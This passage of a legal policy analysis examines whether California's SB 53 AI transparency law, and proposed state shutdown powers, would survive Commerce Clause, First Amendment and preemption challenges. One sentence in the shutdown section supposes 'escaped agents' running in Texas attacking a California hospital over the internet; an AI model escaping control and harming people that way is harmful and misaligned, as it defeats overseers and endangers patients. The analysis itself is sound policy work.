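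Mezzina illustrated the *Pike* test with an Iowa ban on 65-foot trucks, which nearby states allowed. Trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks. The Supreme Court found the burden heavy and did not believe Iowa's claim that the ban made its roads safer.

According to *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article on state antitrust laws, challengers have had the most success this way against state rules on transport and national sports leagues, where the burden of different rules in each state is easy to see. They seldom win this way in other industries.

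In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made the second and third rules harder to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. The producers conceded that the law burdened California farms as much as others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*. But they argued that states can almost never pass laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. The Court disagreed and upheld the law.

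Three justices would have abandoned the *Pike* test for cases like this one, but six wanted to keep it, as *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* explains (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025, written for Andreessen Horowitz). Four justices saw no substantial burden, partly because farmers could change their methods, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Mezzina said five justices disagreed with that reasoning, but that it might still bind lower courts under the rules for interpreting divided decisions.

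The rule against one state controlling others also survives in some form. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on the price of certain insulin products. The law applied to sales outside Minnesota if a Minnesota consumer eventually got the drug.

### Applying the clause to a publication duty

SB 53 should easily satisfy the rule against discrimination. It treats developers alike wherever they are, and California companies bear much of the cost because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state.

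SB 53's geographic reach is a greater weakness. The law has no clause limiting it to models developed or used in California, and it requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a model. William Jay, another lawyer on the panel, objected that under laws of this kind a company cannot release a model anywhere until it has filed a state's paperwork. He called this burden "the camel's nose into the tent", though he thought it might be small.

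Read literally, SB 53 requires a transparency report even from a Texas company that releases a frontier model only to customers in Texas. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer, said a court might avoid the constitutional problem by reading such a law to cover only products deployed, used or sold within the state. SB 53 would then not apply to the Texas company, but it would remain in force for companies that serve Californians.

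Perault and Ramaswamy argued that developers could not limit their compliance to one state, because a disclosure has to cover the company's practices everywhere. That is true of an SB 53 framework, but it does not make the framework expensive. A developer has to write a document, which most large developers had already done, while a pork producer might have had to rebuild its barns to keep selling in California.

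They also worried about startups, which have fewer lawyers and often cannot pass on costs because their products are free. This objection has little force against SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Their point about open models is stronger. A farmer can stop selling pork in California, but a developer cannot keep a model out of the state once anyone can download it. Even so, SB 53 would mostly require that developer to publish and report information.

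Under the *Pike* test, a court would also consider the law's benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy doubted that required safety documents and procedures make people safer. Bullock answered that courts usually leave that policy judgment to legislatures. He also noted that the Court in *Pike* had set safety laws apart as a field in which it had long accepted local rules.

California can cite the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence of danger. A challenger could reply that, by the state's own reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Even so, the law's duties cost little to meet, so a "clearly excessive" burden would be hard to show. Bullock expected state frontier safety laws to survive a Commerce Clause challenge.

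Industry groups were preparing the opposite case before Trump signed the order. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, commissioned a legal memo from Arnold & Porter, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated nine days before the signing.

### Applying the clause to a shutdown order

The shutdown power that California officials proposed in November would be harder to defend. Mezzina contrasted the actual pork law, which regulated sales in California, with a hypothetical one that banned raising pigs inhumanely in any state if the meat later reached California. He thought the second kind of law would still raise serious questions after *Ross*.

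A California order to shut down a model running in a Texas data center resembles the imaginary pork law because it would direct what happens in Texas. A cap on AI that designs its successor also resembles that law if it covers research in any state by a developer whose models Californians can use.

California could limit a shutdown order to users within the state. Mezzina described a case in which CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on its online videos. The state argued that CNN could detect visitors from California and caption videos only for them. A developer could block California users in the same way, but that would not stop escaped agents in Texas from attacking a California hospital over the internet. The state's best argument would be that it is responding to a danger inside its borders. California would also have a stronger claim over a company that runs the model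 from an office in the state.

California could win under the *Pike* test in a real emergency. A nationwide shutdown would interrupt many businesses, but preventing mass deaths could justify the interruption. If the danger turned out to be slight, a court would find the burden much harder to accept. California might also pass the *Pike* test but still lose because it had regulated conduct in another state.

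Some scholars want courts to adopt a different test now that *Ross* has narrowed this one. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes asking whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. It relies on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it considered existing services adequate. In that case, Justice Louis Brandeis distinguished laws that burden interstate commerce from laws that obstruct it. Under this test, a duty to publish would probably count as a burden, while an order to stop a national service might count as an obstruction.

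### Compelled speech and who can sue over it

SB 53's reliance on disclosure is a weakness under the First Amendment because the law requires companies to speak. xAI objects to the same kind of requirement in its challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses two groups of cases that add to the risk for SB 53's frameworks. In one case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report how their products might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce that risk. An SB 53 framework also has to describe a risk and the company's response, but the risk comes from the company's own model rather than from other people's speech.

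In the other cases, courts struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic risk from AI.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advised lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the facts to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. SB 53 matches this advice only partly. It requires companies to disclose facts such as a model's release date and lets them choose their own risk thresholds, but it defines the catastrophic risk they must discuss.

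A rule on conduct is usually less vulnerable to this kind of claim. If California required developers to run hacking tests offline, it would be regulating how they test, not what they say. A ban on releasing a model could be more vulnerable, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech.

The federal government cannot easily use SB 53's First Amendment weakness on its own, because the speech at issue belongs to companies. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, questioned whether the Justice Department had authority to bring certain suits against states to protect federal interests. The department had an easier route in Colorado, because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join private equal protection suits over race or sex. No similar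 statute covers compelled speech, though the department could still file a brief supporting a company.

The department has a stronger basis for suing on its own over preemption, but SB 53 is strong on that issue. A company has the best chance of defeating the law, mainly through a First Amendment claim.

### The political case for leaving SB 53 alone

An attack on SB 53 would have little support from the companies the law covers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. Bullock described SB 53 as light-touch. The law also has some conservative support, since AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point.

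Defeating SB 53 alone would also achieve little once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reported signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and also cited bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, sponsored the Michigan bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The White House Accord of September makes a federal attack on SB 53 more awkward. The administration asked companies to strengthen their internal governance and use of outside assessors, so it would be hard to call SB 53 onerous for making the same companies describe both.

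There are also political reasons to attack the law. The New Republic wrote that SB 53 immediately became "a top target in Washington", and the leaked draft of the order supports this by criticizing the law by name. A lawsuit against California would also be a fight with Newsom, a likely Democratic presidential candidate, so its political value would depend little on what SB 53 requires.

Opponents can also cite the spread of similar laws as an argument against them. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complained that lawmakers in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York were trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". If large developers publish the same documents everywhere to satisfy a few states, those states in effect set a national rule. The complaint is more serious when the rule restricts what companies can build or sell.

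In November 2026 the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). It is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The task force's work gives the department no reason to challenge a law on reporting AI incidents, but does not prevent it from doing so.

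### Whether Congress would bother to preempt it

SB 53's focus on disclosure will not protect it if Congress decides to preempt state AI laws. As Farlow noted in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, an article about the failed 2025 moratorium, the Constitution clearly gives Congress the power to suspend such laws. One sentence in a federal statute could displace both a publication duty and a shutdown power.

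Disclosure could still affect what Congress offers in return for preemption. A federal duty to publish safety frameworks would be a small burden for most large developers, so a bill's sponsors could offer it in exchange. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 proposed roughly this trade.

This makes SB 53 a convenient model for the federal law that might replace it. If Congress followed that model, SB 53's main requirements would survive, but California could lose the power to enforce or strengthen them. ARI opposed using SB 53 as the federal standard, partly because compliance is hard to verify. Mandatory audits and a shutdown power would be harder to include in a federal law, because industry and the administration would have more reason to object.

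Lawmakers may also vote for a preemption bill because of its other provisions. The June draft, for example, would have extended a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

Government Executive reported after the November elections that Democrats would take control of Congress in 2027, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely. A deal is still possible, since the June draft had a Democratic co-author.

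### Four measures compared

The table compares two disclosure measures with two prescriptive ones.

| Measure | Main type of duty | Main legal weak point | Who attacked it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own framework | Compelled speech, especially in the framework | The leaked draft order criticized it; no known lawsuit | In force |
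| AB 2013 | Disclosure | Compelled speech and trade secrets | xAI | In force; xAI's appeal was pending in late November |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Prescriptive | Equal protection and free speech | xAI and the Justice Department | Colorado suspended enforcement, then replaced the Act |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Prescriptive | Control of conduct in other states; due process for shutdown orders | No lawsuit, because they are not yet law | Lawmakers are preparing bills |

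Colorado's prescriptive law fared worst, but the state had wanted to revise it since 2024, and no court ruled on its validity. One case cannot show that prescriptive laws are generally easier to defeat.

California's two disclosure laws, AB 2013 and SB 53, are a better comparison, because xAI sued over only AB 2013. SB 53's low cost and its rule allowing redaction of trade secrets therefore probably protected it more than its status as a disclosure law.

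### Other explanations for the lack of a lawsuit

**No enforcement.** California is not known to have penalized anyone under SB 53. That may have made a lawsuit less urgent, but it would not have prevented one. xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before that law took effect, and *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the state had not yet enforced it. The company also sued over the Colorado and Minnesota laws before they took effect.

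A better-supported explanation is that no company has been willing to sue over SB 53. The Justice Department's two known court filings against state AI laws both backed lawsuits that xAI had started. xAI also seems the company most likely to challenge SB 53, because SpaceX now owns it and SpaceX's revenue probably makes xAI a large frontier developer subject to the law's heavier duties.

This explanation also overlaps with the idea that SB 53's design protected it. The law requires little of companies beyond what they already did, so they may have chosen not to sue, whatever the strength of the legal arguments.

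**A focus on discrimination rules.** Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the December order named only Colorado's law, which was also at the center of the Federal Trade Commission's July proposal. SB 53 does not regulate discrimination, so it may simply have been a lower priority. But the department also opposed a law unrelated to discrimination, Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake intimate images.

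**Lack of time.** The department has had a litigation task force since January 2026. It moved to join xAI's Colorado case only 15 days after the company sued, so it can act quickly when someone else has prepared the lawsuit. Building a case from scratch takes longer. Klapper and colleagues asked whether the task force would have enough staff and whether it would proceed state by state or issue by issue. The Commerce Department's overdue list of onerous laws also suggests this work moved slowly or had low priority.

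The explanations that best fit the record are that no company has sued and that the administration has had other priorities. Both could change quickly. For example, a developer could sue over a demand that it revise its framework, and the Justice Department could support the suit within weeks.

### Why California chose disclosure

The available evidence does not suggest that California chose disclosure to protect SB 53 from federal attack. Wiener based the law on the recommendations of Newsom's expert working group. He has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre.

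The legislature gave similar reasons in the law's opening findings. It cited the experts' recommendations, the need for public trust, inconsistent reporting by developers and a desire to avoid burdening smaller companies (California Legislature). It did not mention the risk of a federal lawsuit in the findings.

Industry pressure explains some of the law's limits. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them. ARI quoted Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

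The timing also makes a defensive motive less likely. Trump signed the 2025 budget bill, without the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, five days before Wiener announced the new version of SB 53. The draft order that criticized SB 53 leaked in November, after Newsom had signed the law.

Lawmakers considered federal law, but SB 53's clauses about it mainly help the state law operate alongside federal rules. They do little to protect it from a constitutional challenge.

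Drafters who mainly wanted the law to survive in court would also have had reason not to make companies publish accounts of risk. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against California's reporting rules for social media companies a year before SB 53 passed, yet SB 53 requires AI companies to publish frameworks. Allowing redactions and confidential reports reduces the law's legal risk, but it also addresses the companies' concerns about trade secrets and security.

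### How mandatory rules would change the answer

If California adopts the November proposals, its AI laws will rely less on compelling companies to speak and more on regulating what they do. Federal lawyers would then have stronger arguments about interstate commerce. They could also sue over interference with federal operations if a rule stopped an agency from using a model.

Compulsory inspections would raise another constitutional issue, because a court might treat evaluators' visits to a company's laboratory as government searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest records to police on demand, because owners had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral official. California could give developers that chance before a routine inspection and reserve immediate access for emergencies.

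Companies would also have more reason to sue. A developer that is willing to publish a framework might not accept an order to turn off its main product. Support from Anthropic or OpenAI would not prevent a lawsuit, since it takes only one company to sue.

The administration's reaction would probably depend on what the rule required. Moses predicted federal resistance to any binding safety requirement. He also wrote that the Justice Department's task force targets California's laws, though the memo that created the task force names no state law. An audit requirement would be hard to attack politically after the White House asked companies to hire auditors. A cap on AI research or a state shutdown order would conflict more directly with the administration's goal of "minimally burdensome" rules.

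Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk by limiting new rules to companies and models with a clear connection to California. They could also put the mandatory rules in a separate statute. SB 53's severability clause should protect its existing duties if a court strikes down an amendment, but a separate law would make it easier to keep those duties out of the dispute.
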